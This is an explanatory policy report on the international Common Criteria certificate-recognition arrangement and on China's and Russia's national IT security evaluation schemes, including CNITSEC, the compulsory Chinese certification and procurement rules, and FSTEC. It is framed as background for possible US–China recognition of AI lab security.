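# China's and Russia's National Security Evaluation Schemes and the Prospects for US–China Recognition of AI Lab Security

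## How national security evaluations are recognized abroad

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (the Common Criteria) is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for specifying what security hardware or software should provide and checking whether it does. Governments use it mainly when buying products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it in the 1990s to replace separate American, Canadian and European rulebooks, so that a company selling to several governments would face one set of requirements.

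A shared standard saves a company little if every government repeats the evaluation, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Several states therefore signed a separate agreement, now called the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which members accept each other's certificates. It had thirteen members in May 2000, according to NSA's *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000), and has 36 on the latest official list. China and Russia are not members, but both have translated the standard (China's version is GB/T 18336) and run their own certification schemes.

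Under the Arrangement, governments have relied for more than two decades on security findings made by others. This makes it a useful precedent for the harder question of whether the United States and China could accept each other's findings about the security of AI laboratories.

### What an evaluation examines

An evaluation starts from the security target, a document in which the developer describes the product, the threats it should withstand, the operating environment it needs to withstand them, and the security properties it is claimed to have. The laboratory checks the product only against those claims, so two firewalls can both hold Common Criteria certificates for quite different lists of claims.

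The standard contains two catalogues of requirements that developers use to write a security target. Functional requirements cover what the product does, such as how it identifies a user or which roles may read which files. Assurance requirements cover the work that gives a buyer grounds to believe the functions operate as claimed. For example, the developer may have to keep all source code under change control, or the laboratory may have to repeat some of the developer's tests. Because developers could otherwise pick convenient claims, a community of users can write a Protection Profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, and buyers can insist on it.

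The assumptions in these documents matter as much as the claims. Microsoft had versions of Windows certified against a profile written on the assumption that every system the computer communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security policy. An ordinary office computer with an internet connection does not meet that condition. The certificate was sound for the configuration the laboratory examined, but a buyer who ran Windows any other way learned little from it.

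Most developers choose one of the standard's seven packages of assurance requirements, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), rather than selecting requirements individually. At EAL 1, the cheapest, the laboratory tests the product against a description of its functions. At EAL 2, the developer also provides a basic description of the design and its own test results. At EAL 4, the laboratory gets access to source code and examines at least a sample, and EAL 7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. As the Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme explains to applicants, a higher level means that evaluators verified the claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure. It also means that the developer revealed more, which is sensitive if the evaluator answers to a foreign government.

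The developer hires an accredited laboratory to do the technical work. A national certification body, usually a government agency, then confirms the laboratory's result and issues the certificate. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, every certificate must be accompanied by a certification report and the security target, so a buyer can look up what the laboratory examined and how to use the product securely. A foreign government that accepts the certificate relies on the certification body's supervision of a laboratory that the government may never have dealt with.

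A certificate also becomes outdated, since it records which version and configuration a laboratory evaluated and does not show whether the product is secure today. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) thinks buyers often overlook this limit. The members of the Arrangement acknowledged the problem in 2017 by agreeing to limit how long a certificate stays current. Since June 2019 they have moved certificates to an archive after five years.

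### What members undertake, and who may issue

The Arrangement aims to let a government buy or use a certified product without further evaluation. To make this acceptable, every body that issues certificates should meet "high and consistent standards", according to *About The Common Criteria* on the Common Criteria Portal, the members' official website. A Management Committee of senior officials from the signatory countries runs the Arrangement, which has a lower status than a treaty.

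The signatories are government bodies, and many belong to defence or intelligence establishments. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* gives the American scheme a Department of Defense address at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. Spain's certification body belongs to the National Cryptologic Centre, part of the country's intelligence service, and Greece takes part through its National Intelligence Service. An objection to a Chinese or Russian evaluator based only on its intelligence ties would also apply to several existing members, so it would have to rest on which country's intelligence service is involved.

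Certificate-authorizing members issue certificates that all other members accept. The remaining members, called certificate-consuming members, accept these certificates but issue none that the others have agreed to recognize. Ukraine joined as a consuming member in June 2025, which Interfax-Ukraine (2025) said meant recognizing other members' certificates "without re-testing or re-certification". Cyprus made the same commitment that July, according to its Digital Security Authority.

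Half the members therefore recognize certificates without issuing any, and some of them chose to do so after having been issuers. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre cited weak demand and the shrinking relevance of evaluating products one by one in a statement on the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* page, and said the United Kingdom would continue to recognize certificates issued elsewhere. New Zealand gave up its issuing role in 2021.

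A government that wants to join must intend to uphold the Arrangement's principles, and under the 2014 text it also needs the unanimous consent of the 36 existing members. The United States could therefore block China from joining, and Ukraine has been able to block Russia since last year.

Becoming an issuing member takes longer. In *Another major step towards cybersecurity certification* (2025), the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium called consuming membership a necessary step towards building its own certification capacity. ICTIP, the Ukrainian institute that attends the Arrangement's meetings, lists participation in the governing bodies among the conditions for Ukraine to become an issuing member. The candidate must also pass a shadow certification, in which experts from existing issuing members watch its certification body do real work and judge how well that body supervises the laboratory.

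Becoming an issuing member can take years. Qatar joined as a consuming member in 2015. Auditors from the Indian and Malaysian certification bodies later found that its scheme met the conditions, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar obtains cybersecurity certification from CCRA* (2023), and the members accepted it as an issuer in March 2023. Poland needed a little over four years, from December 2018 to February 2023. After that, peers periodically assess issuing members under a procedure whose title includes the word "voluntary".

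These checks test whether the foreign certification body is competent. Once members are satisfied that it is, they accept its certificates without repeating its product evaluations. To gain issuing status, China or Russia would have to let officials of other governments watch a state certification body at work.

### How far recognition reaches

Members recognize certificates only up to a set assurance level. Under the Arrangement of May 2000, they recognized evaluations up to EAL 4. Its replacement, which took effect in September 2014, lowered the general ceiling to EAL 2, optionally with flaw remediation, meaning the developer's procedures for receiving reports of security flaws and sending out corrections. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by the German certification body BSI, describes a transition period until September 2017 for evaluations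 already under way and for maintaining older certificates.

Recognition can extend above EAL 2, to assurance activities drawn from levels up to EAL 4, only if the product conforms to a collaborative Protection Profile. An international technical community, a group of specialists endorsed by the Management Committee, writes each profile for a single type of product. Without such a profile, a certificate at EAL 3 or above counts as EAL 2 for recognition, under the rule on the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* page. If Germany certified a smart card at EAL 5 without a collaborative profile, Canada would only have to recognize the EAL 2 part of the work.

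The members had settled on this direction in a vision statement of September 2012. They wanted results that were comparable and reproducible across countries, at a cost and speed that suppliers could accept. Assurance levels serve that purpose poorly because they fix the kind of evidence a laboratory must examine for any product and leave much to the laboratory's judgement. A collaborative profile can set out the tests for a particular type of product, such as a network device, in enough detail that laboratories in Seoul and Madrid should reach the same result. After fourteen years of recognizing each other's general EAL 4 certificates, the members therefore decided to rely less on each other's judgement and more on test instructions they had written together.

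At the lower ceiling of EAL 2, a general evaluation does not require the developer to show source code to anyone, so the evaluations most easily recognized abroad also require the least disclosure.

Smaller groups with closer ties have gone further. Several European states long recognized each other's certificates at higher levels, and the European Union has now built a common scheme, the EUCC. The old national schemes in the EU have been barred from issuing new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC* by the certification company atsec, which is itself authorized under the new scheme up to the equivalent of EAL 5. This change complicates the worldwide Arrangement, because seven of its 18 issuing members are EU states. Belgium's agency wrote in March 2025 only that mutual recognition between the two systems was "envisaged", not that it was in force.

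The 2014 text also lets a member refuse to recognize a certificate if doing so would breach national, international or European law. A member may refuse when the product would protect classified information too, but only for that use. This second exception is the one specifically about national security, and it is fairly narrow. The legal exception is potentially much wider, since each member writes its own laws.

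Recognizing a certificate spares the supplier a second evaluation, but it doesn't oblige a government to buy the product, even when no exception is invoked. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises buyers on its *Common Criteria* page that a technical assessment should never be their only measure of risk, and lists the supplier's reputation and country of origin among the other factors to consider.

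### Who belongs, and who has asked to

As of 24 September 2026, the official list had 36 members, of which 18 issue certificates and 18, the consuming members, only accept them. The issuing members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. The consuming members are Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The count may have risen since, because the programme of the members' annual conference scheduled a ceremony for new members on 29 September (ICCC, *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony*, 2026).

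China and Russia are in neither group, but membership extends beyond Western allies to India and Pakistan, which are rivals, and to Ethiopia, Qatar and Indonesia.

The Arrangement's public announcements do not show that China or Russia tried to join. From October 2016 to December 2025 the Common Criteria Portal reported nine accessions and several changes of status, and none of these items concerns either country as a member, an applicant or a state that was turned away. This is weak evidence that neither tried, because the page reports admissions and would not record a private approach that met with reluctance, and any approach before late 2016 would fall outside the period. The announcements are equally consistent with two states that never wanted to join and with two that stayed out because they expected a veto. A claim that the Arrangement shut them out, or that they rejected it, needs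 other evidence.

### Sharing a standard and accepting a certificate

Two states may use the same standard. They may also apply it in the same way, so that their laboratories would pass and fail the same products. And one may accept the other's certificate instead of doing its own evaluation. These situations can exist separately, but commentary on this subject often conflates them.

Any country can translate ISO/IEC 15408, which ISO publishes, and make it national law without anyone's permission. But countries that use the standard may be using different editions. The members published a major revision in November 2022, and the retailer iTeh Standards was already offering a 2026 edition of the first part in May 2026, according to its *Major Information Technology Standards for Security and Digital Product Passports* (2026). A state that adopted an older edition can truthfully say that it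 uses ISO/IEC 15408, even though its laboratories work from a different text than laboratories using a newer edition.

Translating the standard does not ensure that states apply it in the same way, which is harder to achieve. The members use a common evaluation methodology, supporting documents for particular technologies, shadow certifications and peer assessments to make national practice more consistent, but differences remain. The American scheme accepts products for evaluation only against approved Protection Profiles, while other members have kept the assurance levels. According to ICCC's *Common Criteria Challenges in Mutual Recognition* (2026), officials from several national schemes were due to discuss at this year's conference whether members were getting any closer to "true mutual recognition". If states that inspect each other's certification bodies still have to ask this, nobody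 should assume that two states with no such contact apply the standard in the same way.

Accepting a certificate is also a political act. The Common Criteria Portal calls the standard the "technical basis" of the Arrangement, but using the standard does not oblige a state to accept other states' certificates. The other members had to admit Ukraine before its recognition of their certificates counted under the Arrangement, and they still have not agreed to recognize any certificates Ukraine might issue. A state could in principle match the members' practice in every detail and remain outside because one member did not vote to admit it.

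Recognition also depends on which body issues a certificate, whatever the nationality of the company that receives it. In July 2026 the Chinese camera maker Hikvision (2026) announced that one of its lines of network cameras had obtained a certificate under the European Union's scheme. A Chinese company can thus earn a foreign certificate by submitting its product to a foreign scheme, without its government joining any arrangement. But because China is outside the Arrangement, no member has promised to accept certificates issued by Chinese state evaluators, and China has made no promise under the Arrangement to accept foreign ones.

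## China's case for its own evaluation scheme

The Chinese government has evaluated IT products through its own body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), since approving its creation in 1998. In its profile, *China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center* (2017), CNITSEC argues that security products and systems are sensitive by nature and directly affect a country's security and economic interests. It says governments therefore use standards, evaluation and certification to control how these products are developed, produced, sold, used, imported and exported. CNITSEC adds that the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea all built national evaluation schemes, so on this view China is exercising an ordinary power of government and was not the first to do so.

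### Why judge foreign products at home

CNITSEC makes the same appeal to national security when it describes its services. Its white paper on system evaluation, *信息系统安全测评业务白皮书* (2008), opens by calling the security of information systems a major issue for national stability. Its *信息技术产品分级评估业务白皮书* (2017) says that its product evaluations are meant to promote products that are "secure and controllable", especially in fields related to national security.

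CNITSEC leaves "controllable" undefined there. In Chinese policy language, the word means roughly that the user's country, rather than a foreign supplier or government, ultimately decides how a product behaves and whether it stays available. For example, two ministries issued rules for buying government computers in December 2023. According to the news site Asia Times, these require suppliers to give a year's notice before ending a supply contract and to maintain a discontinued product for six more years.

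CNITSEC does not spell out the rest of the argument, but it can be inferred. A ministry or power company that installs a foreign firewall relies on someone's judgement that it is safe. If China recognized certificates from members of the Arrangement, that judgement could come from the American scheme, which the National Security Agency runs at Fort Meade. Few governments would let a rival's signals intelligence agency vouch for the equipment that protects their networks.

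The recognition ceiling strengthens the argument. EAL 2 does not require evaluators to examine the source code, so a Chinese buyer relying on an EAL 2 certificate would learn that the product does what its documents claim, but very little about functions the documents leave out. Even a perfect evaluation would not make a product controllable in the Chinese sense, because the supplier's government could still forbid the supplier to deliver updates or spare parts.

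ISO/IEC 15408 leaves room for national rules. *GB/T 18336.1-2024* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the current Chinese edition, lists in its introduction matters outside the standard's scope, including the legal framework in which authorities apply it and the mathematical quality of cryptographic algorithms. Since the Chinese text reproduces the international one, every country that uses the standard has to settle these matters for itself. A Chinese scheme with its own laws and cryptography approval is therefore consistent with the standard.

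CNITSEC's comparison with other countries justifies having a national scheme, but not refusing everyone else's certificates. All eight countries on its list belong to the Arrangement, which means they built national schemes and then agreed to accept certificates from each other. To justify refusing certificates, China must also argue that the particular states issuing them might use an evaluation against it. France can assume that Germany would not do this, but China cannot safely assume the same of the United States, and the case for a separate scheme depends mostly on that difference.

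### Four Chinese editions of one international text

China has never objected to the standard itself. The first edition of GB/T 18336, from 2001, was identical to the 1999 ISO text, which in standard-setting means that the national version reproduces the international one with only minimal editorial changes.

Zhang and colleagues date the later revisions to 2008, 2015 and 2024. They don't say which ISO edition the 2008 revision matched, but it was presumably the 2005 edition, the latest complete one at the time. CNITSEC describes the 2015 edition as an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 15408. The 2024 edition corresponds to the 2022 ISO text. Zhang and colleagues list only two editorial changes to Part 1, a different title and an added footnote. Parts 2 and 3, which set out the functional and assurance requirements, are also identical to their 2022 counterparts, according to Code of China's *GB/T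 18336.1-2024*, a translation company's page on the standard. The authorities issued the new edition on 25 April 2024, and it took effect on 1 November.

The revision adopted several changes that the international community had already made. The standard grew to five parts. The fourth is a framework for writing evaluation methods, and the fifth, *GB/T 18336.5-2024*, contains ready-made packages of requirements, including the Evaluation Assurance Levels. Developers can now combine a Protection Profile with add-on modules, for example when a network device also provides a virtual private network. The new edition also includes "exact conformance", which means a developer's security target may contain only the requirements and options that the profile allows. China has adopted the tools for profile-based evaluation, which members of the Arrangement have been moving towards.

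A companion standard, GB/T 30270, describes the minimum actions an evaluator must perform to check each requirement. Its 2024 edition is identical to ISO/IEC 18045:2022, the method that evaluators elsewhere use.

The Chinese texts are already one edition behind. In May 2026, ISO replaced the first part of ISO/IEC 15408 (ISO, 2026) and published a new edition of the evaluation method. The current Chinese edition had then been in force for about eighteen months. Countries that translate international standards normally lag in this way, so the gap is weak evidence about China's intentions.

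CNITSEC is listed first among the organizations that drafted the 2024 text, which also include Tsinghua University, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Huawei and the phone maker OPPO. The national committee responsible for the text, TC260, also sends experts to the ISO group that deals with security standards. According to atsec's *Update on the IT Security Standards in China* (2022), Chinese delegations had proposed several of the standards that the group was drafting. China therefore helps write international security standards but has not joined the agreement on certificates.

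GB/T 18336 is a recommended standard, so it does not by itself require anyone in China to obtain an evaluation. According to atsec, "GB" marks a mandatory standard, while "GB/T" marks a recommended one that organizations adopt voluntarily. The compulsory parts of the Chinese system come from other rules and mostly use other standards.

### How CNITSEC evaluates a product

CNITSEC's own evaluations resemble Common Criteria practice abroad more than any other part of the Chinese system does. They are voluntary, and a developer can apply for any level from EAL 1 to EAL 7. Eligible products include firewalls, smart cards, chips, databases and operating systems. CNITSEC's 2017 white paper, written when the 2015 edition of the standard applied, divides an evaluation into four stages.

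The developer first submits an application. If CNITSEC accepts it, the two sides sign an agreement and the developer pays a fee that depends on the level and the complexity of the product. In the second stage, the developer hands over the product and its documents. Evaluators check whether the documents are complete and adequate, ask for any necessary corrections, and draw up an evaluation plan.

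The third stage is the evaluation itself. Evaluators examine the security target, the design, the user guidance, the developer's own testing and how the developer manages changes and deliveries. They redesign and rerun a sample of the developer's tests. They also attack the product to look for obvious weaknesses that someone could exploit in its intended environment. For some products they also measure performance, using published internet benchmarks for network equipment. If evaluators find a technical fault, the developer can pay for a retest or give up. At the end, a panel of experts reviews the evaluators' report.

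If the panel approves, CNITSEC registers the product, issues a certificate and publishes the result on its website and in its magazine. The certificate lasts three years, compared with the five years the Arrangement's members allow. After that, the developer has to apply for a new evaluation.

The developer reveals more at each level. From EAL 3 upwards, evaluators visit the developer's premises, usually when the work is about 70% complete, to inspect records and working conditions and talk to staff. From EAL 4, the developer must also submit the source code that implements the security functions. CNITSEC says an evaluation usually takes 20 working days at EAL 1, 40 at EAL 2, 60 at EAL 3, 90 at EAL 4 and 120 at EAL 5. These times run from when the developer receives notice that the project has begun until the laboratory issues its technical report, so they exclude the application and the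 expert review.

CNITSEC acts as both laboratory and certification body, which would matter to a government deciding whether to recognize its certificates. It accepts the application, carries out the evaluation, organizes the expert review and issues the certificate. CNITSEC describes itself as an independent third party that represents no commercial interest. That may well be true, but independence from sellers does not mean that a second institution checks the laboratory's work. Foreign experts conducting a shadow certification would want to know how separate CNITSEC's evaluators are from the people who sign the certificates.

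CNITSEC also uses criteria other than GB/T 18336. According to its *工业控制系统产品安全测评服务白皮书*, it tested industrial control equipment, which runs machinery in factories and power stations, against the 2008 edition of that standard and against criteria for particular kinds of product, such as industrial firewalls and gateways. Customers choosing equipment could also ask for tests against their own requirements. Two CNITSEC certificates may therefore reflect rather different tests.

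Besides evaluating products, CNITSEC runs the national vulnerability database, assesses security companies and their staff, and says it has completed hundreds of national security reviews. *测评公告（2024年第33号）* (2024), its December 2024 announcement of newly certified security instructors, describes its functions in much the same way. This broad role supports the Chinese argument in one way, since an evaluator that also studies vulnerabilities knows better what to look for. It also explains why a foreign developer might hesitate to hand over source code.

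### Certification before sale

A company can sell most IT products in China without dealing with CNITSEC's assurance levels. Products in an official catalogue are an exception. The catalogue covers 4 types of critical network equipment and 34 types of security products, including web application firewalls, intrusion detection systems and secure databases, according to the EU SME Centre's *Are there other certification/license requirements for IT products?*, a guide for European exporters.

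The legal basis is the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017. In April 2023 five authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, changed how the law applies to security products. Since 1 July 2023, *关于调整网络安全专用产品安全管理有关事项的公告* (2023) has required listed security products to pass certification or testing by an approved body before suppliers may sell or provide them. The announcement also ended the separate sales licence that suppliers had needed from the police, and withdrew the 2009 and 2010 notices on mandatory certification, which had drawn foreign governments into a dispute over 13 product types.

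One stated purpose was for authorities to accept certification and test results interchangeably, so that suppliers would not pay for the same work twice. The Chinese term for this, 互认, is also the usual word for mutual recognition between countries. Beijing thus saw within China the same problem that the Recognition Arrangement addresses between countries, and dealt with it by making several of its ministries accept one result.

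China's Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA) set out the procedure in August 2023 in *关于修订网络关键设备和网络安全专用产品安全认证实施规则的公告* (2023). Certification bodies test critical network equipment against one mandatory standard, GB 40050, and security products against another, GB 42250. The rules do not mention GB/T 18336, so a firewall maker that already holds an EAL 4 certificate from CNITSEC still has to show compliance with a different standard before selling the product.

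The examination also differs. The supplier submits a description or manual for the product, a document on its capacity to keep the product secure, and an explanation of how any versions in the same application differ. A laboratory then tests samples and reports to the certification body, which decides whether to grant the certificate. This normally takes no more than 60 days. CNCA's minimum requirements for an application do not include source code, but CNCA leaves the details to each certification body, so some may ask for more.

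The certificate lasts five years, but only if the supplier continues to pass inspections. Certification bodies classify manufacturers by their record of honesty and quality, and use this classification to decide how often to check them. They may retest a product or verify that the version on sale still matches the one they certified. These checks partly address a common complaint about the Common Criteria, that a certificate records the state of a product on one day. A supplier that fails an inspection and does not correct the fault can have its certificate suspended or revoked.

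Another scheme began on 1 July 2026, when rules on cybersecurity labels took effect. Three authorities had issued the rules in April, according to SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2026), a publication by a European standards expert based in China. The newsletter also reported that AI security was the main subject of TC260's first standards week of the year.

### Cryptography and whole systems

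A separate regulator, the State Cryptography Administration, oversees "commercial cryptography", which covers encryption that protects anything other than state secrets, from bank transfers to company email. The EU SME Centre warns exporters that products containing encryption may need certification even if encryption is not their main function. China has also standardized its own algorithms, such as SM2, SM3 and SM4, instead of relying only on those that American and European bodies have chosen.

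The State Cryptography Administration regulates how organizations use cryptographic products as well as the products themselves. Under its *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023), in force since November 2023, assessors examine whether a system uses cryptography lawfully, correctly and effectively. Operators of certain important systems that must by law use commercial cryptography need to have them assessed regularly. Only bodies that the Administration has approved may carry out the assessments. Assessing use makes sense as far as it goes, because even a good encryption product can fail to protect data if an administrator installs it badly or leaves it switched off.

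The Multi-Level Protection Scheme is the broadest of the Chinese schemes and applies to whole information systems. Operators grade each system from 1 to 5 by how much harm would follow if it failed or an attacker got in, with level 5 for the most critical. A protection level reflects how important a system is and therefore how strict its security must be, unlike an Evaluation Assurance Level, with which it is easily confused.

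The scheme has its own standards. GB 17859, from 1999, defines the five levels, and GB/T 22239 lists the basic security requirements for each. Assessors use GB/T 28448, the Standardization Administration of China's *信息安全技术 网络安全等级保护测评要求* (2019). By 2008, CNITSEC was offering protection-level assessments as well as product evaluations, but the two are separate services with separate rules.

In 2020 the authorities sent central ministries and centrally owned companies instructions on applying the scheme. These are available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020). The duty to comply now appears in Article 23 of the revised Cybersecurity Law. In July 2026, police in Xiamen went through that article with technology managers from eight companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Tightens National Sovereignty and Cyber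 Defenses Through Localized Inspections* (2026).

Assessments can be expensive. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Public Sector Hardens Cybersecurity Networks* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a university in Shanxi province offered 900,000 yuan (about $126,000) for assessments of its level 2 and level 3 systems. The assessors were to look for technical and administrative weaknesses and recommend corrections. Bidders needed a certificate from the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute, which helped draft GB/T 18336.

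| Scheme | What assessors examine | Main standards | Compulsory? | Rests on GB/T 18336? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNITSEC product evaluation | A product, at a chosen EAL | GB/T 18336 | No | Yes |
| Catalogue certification or testing | Listed network equipment and security products | GB 40050, GB 42250 | Yes, before sale | No |
| Cryptography approval and assessment | Encryption products and their use in systems | Separate cryptography standards | In cases set by law | No |
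| Multi-Level Protection Scheme | A whole information system | GB 17859, GB/T 22239, GB/T 28448 | Yes | No |

Only the voluntary scheme in the first row has a close counterpart in the Recognition Arrangement. If China joined and other members accepted every certificate CNITSEC issued, China could still keep its three compulsory schemes as they are. A foreign supplier might save the cost of a second EAL evaluation in China, but that evaluation is already voluntary.

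### Buying what the state calls "safe and reliable"

Since late 2023 the Chinese government has relied increasingly on its own purchasing, a more direct instrument. On 26 December 2023 CNITSEC published a list of processors, operating systems and databases that had passed a "safe and reliable" assessment. The same day, the finance and industry ministries issued new rules for government computer purchases. Fortune (2024), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that departments were to use only "safe and reliable" processors.

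The first list contained 18 processors, 6 operating systems and 11 databases, all from Chinese developers. Asia Times identifies CNITSEC as a unit of the Ministry of State Security and reports that applicants submit design and development documents and code in one of two annual rounds. A successful product stays on the list for three years. Reports differ on which offices must comply. Asia Times wrote that the rules cover central, provincial and municipal government but exempt counties and towns, while *China blocks use of Intel and AMD chips in government computers* (2024) says they apply to agencies above township level.

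The assessment is formally open to foreign companies. The announcements did not name Intel, AMD or any other supplier, and Asia Times inferred that American companies could still qualify if they were willing to give CNITSEC their development information. The listed processors include chips from Hygon and Zhaoxin that run the same x86 instruction set as Intel's, so China evidently does not object to the underlying technology.

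The detailed rules make foreign success less likely. *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）* (2023), the government's requirements for operating systems, requires products to support five families of processors, including the Chinese designs LoongArch and SW64. Buyers can choose which of these they need, but Windows, which Microsoft sells for x86 and ARM machines, does not meet the full requirement. Industry standards under the same "safe and reliable" label followed in 2024. The two for operating systems, which appear in *9项电子行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, a list of nine new standards, are written for software built on the open-source Linux kernel, although developers of other systems may consult them.

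Chinese authorities next turned to security software. On 14 January 2026 Reuters reported that they had told Chinese companies to stop using products from roughly a dozen American and Israeli firms. According to Aaj News' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026), these firms included VMware, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point, and officials feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Reuters first cited two people briefed on the matter and could not establish how many companies had received the notice. A later version, The Star's *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026), cited three people and put the number of suppliers at more than a dozen.

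Bloomberg saw the directive itself. Its report, carried by The Edge Singapore, described an instruction to identify products from the named suppliers and replace them with Chinese ones by the first half of 2026. Because two news agencies confirmed the instruction through different evidence, its existence is hard to doubt. It is much less clear how widely it applied and how many companies obeyed.

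The government has acted openly since then. On 22 June 2026 the finance ministry barred all government agencies from buying products from 46 American companies, according to China Daily's *China bans government procurement from 46 US companies* (2026). On 6 August the internet regulator announced a review of the products that Palo Alto Networks sells in China. The official reasons were to protect critical infrastructure, prevent cybersecurity risks and safeguard national security, according to People's Daily's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026). The announcement suggests that the company still had products on the Chinese market seven months after the reported instruction.

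Such a review can lead to a purchasing ban. In May 2023, according to Asia Times, the regulator's review office barred operators of key infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American memory chip maker.

These measures fit China's argument about control better than its argument about evaluation. If the only problem were that foreign laboratories cannot be trusted, CNITSEC could examine a Fortinet firewall itself, including the source code, and approve or reject it. A ban on named suppliers excludes their products regardless of what that examination would find. The ban makes sense if the authorities believe that no evaluation can rule out a harmful later update, or that dependence on an American supplier is a risk in itself. Both beliefs are reasonable, but they would apply equally to a product that had passed evaluation, whoever conducted it.

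### Stated and inferred reasons for staying outside

CNITSEC's profile and 2017 white paper, the April 2023 announcement and CNCA's certification rules explain why China evaluates products itself, but none mentions the Recognition Arrangement or gives an official reason for not joining it. Officials may have given one elsewhere, or they may never have felt the need to.

The closest thing to a statement from CNITSEC on mutual recognition is a passage headed "national authority, international recognition" in the 2017 white paper. In it, CNITSEC advertises its use of an identical standard and internationally common methods, which it says provide a basis for recognition abroad. The passage is promotional language aimed at customers, but CNITSEC would hardly present recognition as a selling point if it rejected mutual recognition on principle.

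Outside observers have suggested other motives. In *National Security and China's Information Security Standards*, a report for the American think tank CSIS, Ahrens argued that the Multi-Level Protection Scheme in practice shielded much of Chinese industry from foreign competition, notably by requiring domestic products from level 3 upwards, but accepted that some of the security claims might be valid. Reuters likewise linked the January 2026 instruction to Beijing's wish to replace Western technology. Some commentators quoted by Asia Times saw the 2023 purchasing rules as a reminder to American companies to keep investing in China.

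These explanations all concern Chinese regulation or purchasing, not membership of the Arrangement. Someone who favours domestic industry might well prefer to stay outside it, but that would need separate evidence. Either of two rules in the Arrangement could also have put Beijing off. The United States can veto new members, and China would face foreign inspection before it could issue certificates.

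China may have stayed out of the arrangement simply because it would gain too little to justify the obligations of membership. Chinese manufacturers already get recognized certificates from foreign schemes. Huawei's Mate 40 Pro phone received an Italian certificate in January 2022 and OPPO's Find X5 Pro a Swedish one that March, according to atsec, whose laboratories carried out both evaluations. Membership would therefore add little for these exporters, apart from the convenience of evaluation at home if China became an issuer. In return, China would have to recognize certificates from 18 foreign schemes. A government could decide to stay out for these reasons without objecting to the standard or testing whether the United States would veto its membership.

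## Russia's case for keeping FSTEC certification

Russia, like China, uses a translation of the Common Criteria without belonging to the Recognition Arrangement. Its scheme developed around a more specific technical concern, that a product may contain functions missing from its documentation, such as a second password known only to the manufacturer. Russian regulators call these undeclared capabilities. A laboratory that tests a firewall against its manual can confirm that the listed functions work, but it cannot write tests for functions it does not know about. To find those, it has to examine the program itself, preferably its source code.

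The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which dates from 2004 and answers to the Ministry of Defence, is the main agency responsible for certification. *Pavlov's Digital House*, a study by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes FSTEC as an openly military organization that protects state secrets and supports counterintelligence. Its board in 2018 included senior officials from the General Staff, the FSB security service and the SVR foreign intelligence service. FSTEC writes the requirements for security products, accredits the laboratories that test them and signs the certificates.

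### Hidden functions and the state's own secrets

Russia's certification scheme had both security and economic aims from the start. FSTEC's predecessor, the State Technical Commission, set them out in *Положение о сертификации средств защиты информации* (1995), the regulation that organized the scheme. The security aims included carrying out the law on state secrets, defending against foreign technical intelligence and ensuring national security "in the information sphere". The Commission also wanted to help develop a market for secure technology and to pursue a single industrial policy.

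The regulation made certification compulsory for tools that protect state secrets and other legally restricted information. The requirement also covered control systems at environmentally hazardous plants and at sites important to defence or the economy. Certification was otherwise voluntary.

The Russian argument is that the state bears the loss if its secrets leak, so it should decide how closely to examine a product before trusting it with them. A hostile intelligence service would use a function that the security target does not describe, and an honest evaluation of the declared functions would miss it. EAL 2, the general ceiling for recognition, does not require source code, so a Russian ministry that accepted an EAL 2 certificate would learn almost nothing about undeclared functions, the risk that worries it most.

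Russia's argument is stronger than China's in at least one respect, because it holds even if the foreign laboratory is competent and honest. Russia could trust the German certification body completely and still find an EAL 2 evaluation too shallow. China's case depends mostly on distrust of the countries that issue certificates.

For the same reason, the argument does not justify refusing all foreign certificates. If shallow examination is the problem, Russia could accept deeper evaluations, or ask for a source-code review on top of a foreign certificate. The 1995 regulation allowed an applicant to send a copy of a foreign certificate to the Commission, which had two months to decide whether to recognize it or require tests. If the Commission recognized the certificate, the applicant received a Russian one. It is unclear how often applicants used this route, but the scheme's founders evidently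 did not think that protecting state secrets ruled out recognition in principle.

FSTEC later dropped the route. Its current rules, *Положение о системе сертификации средств защиты информации* (2018), approved by Order No. 55, list twelve certification procedures, from the application to the withdrawal of a certificate, but not recognition of a foreign certificate. The order gives no reason for the change and does not mention the Recognition Arrangement.

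Source-code review may not reveal whether a flaw was deliberate, because a skilled saboteur would make a hidden function look like an ordinary programming mistake. FSTEC's current rules avoid the question of intent by requiring laboratories to look for both vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities, and by requiring the certificate holder to remove both. An evaluator may still overlook a well-disguised flaw in a large program, so a clean result reduces the risk without eliminating it.

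### From the Orange Book to Protection Profiles

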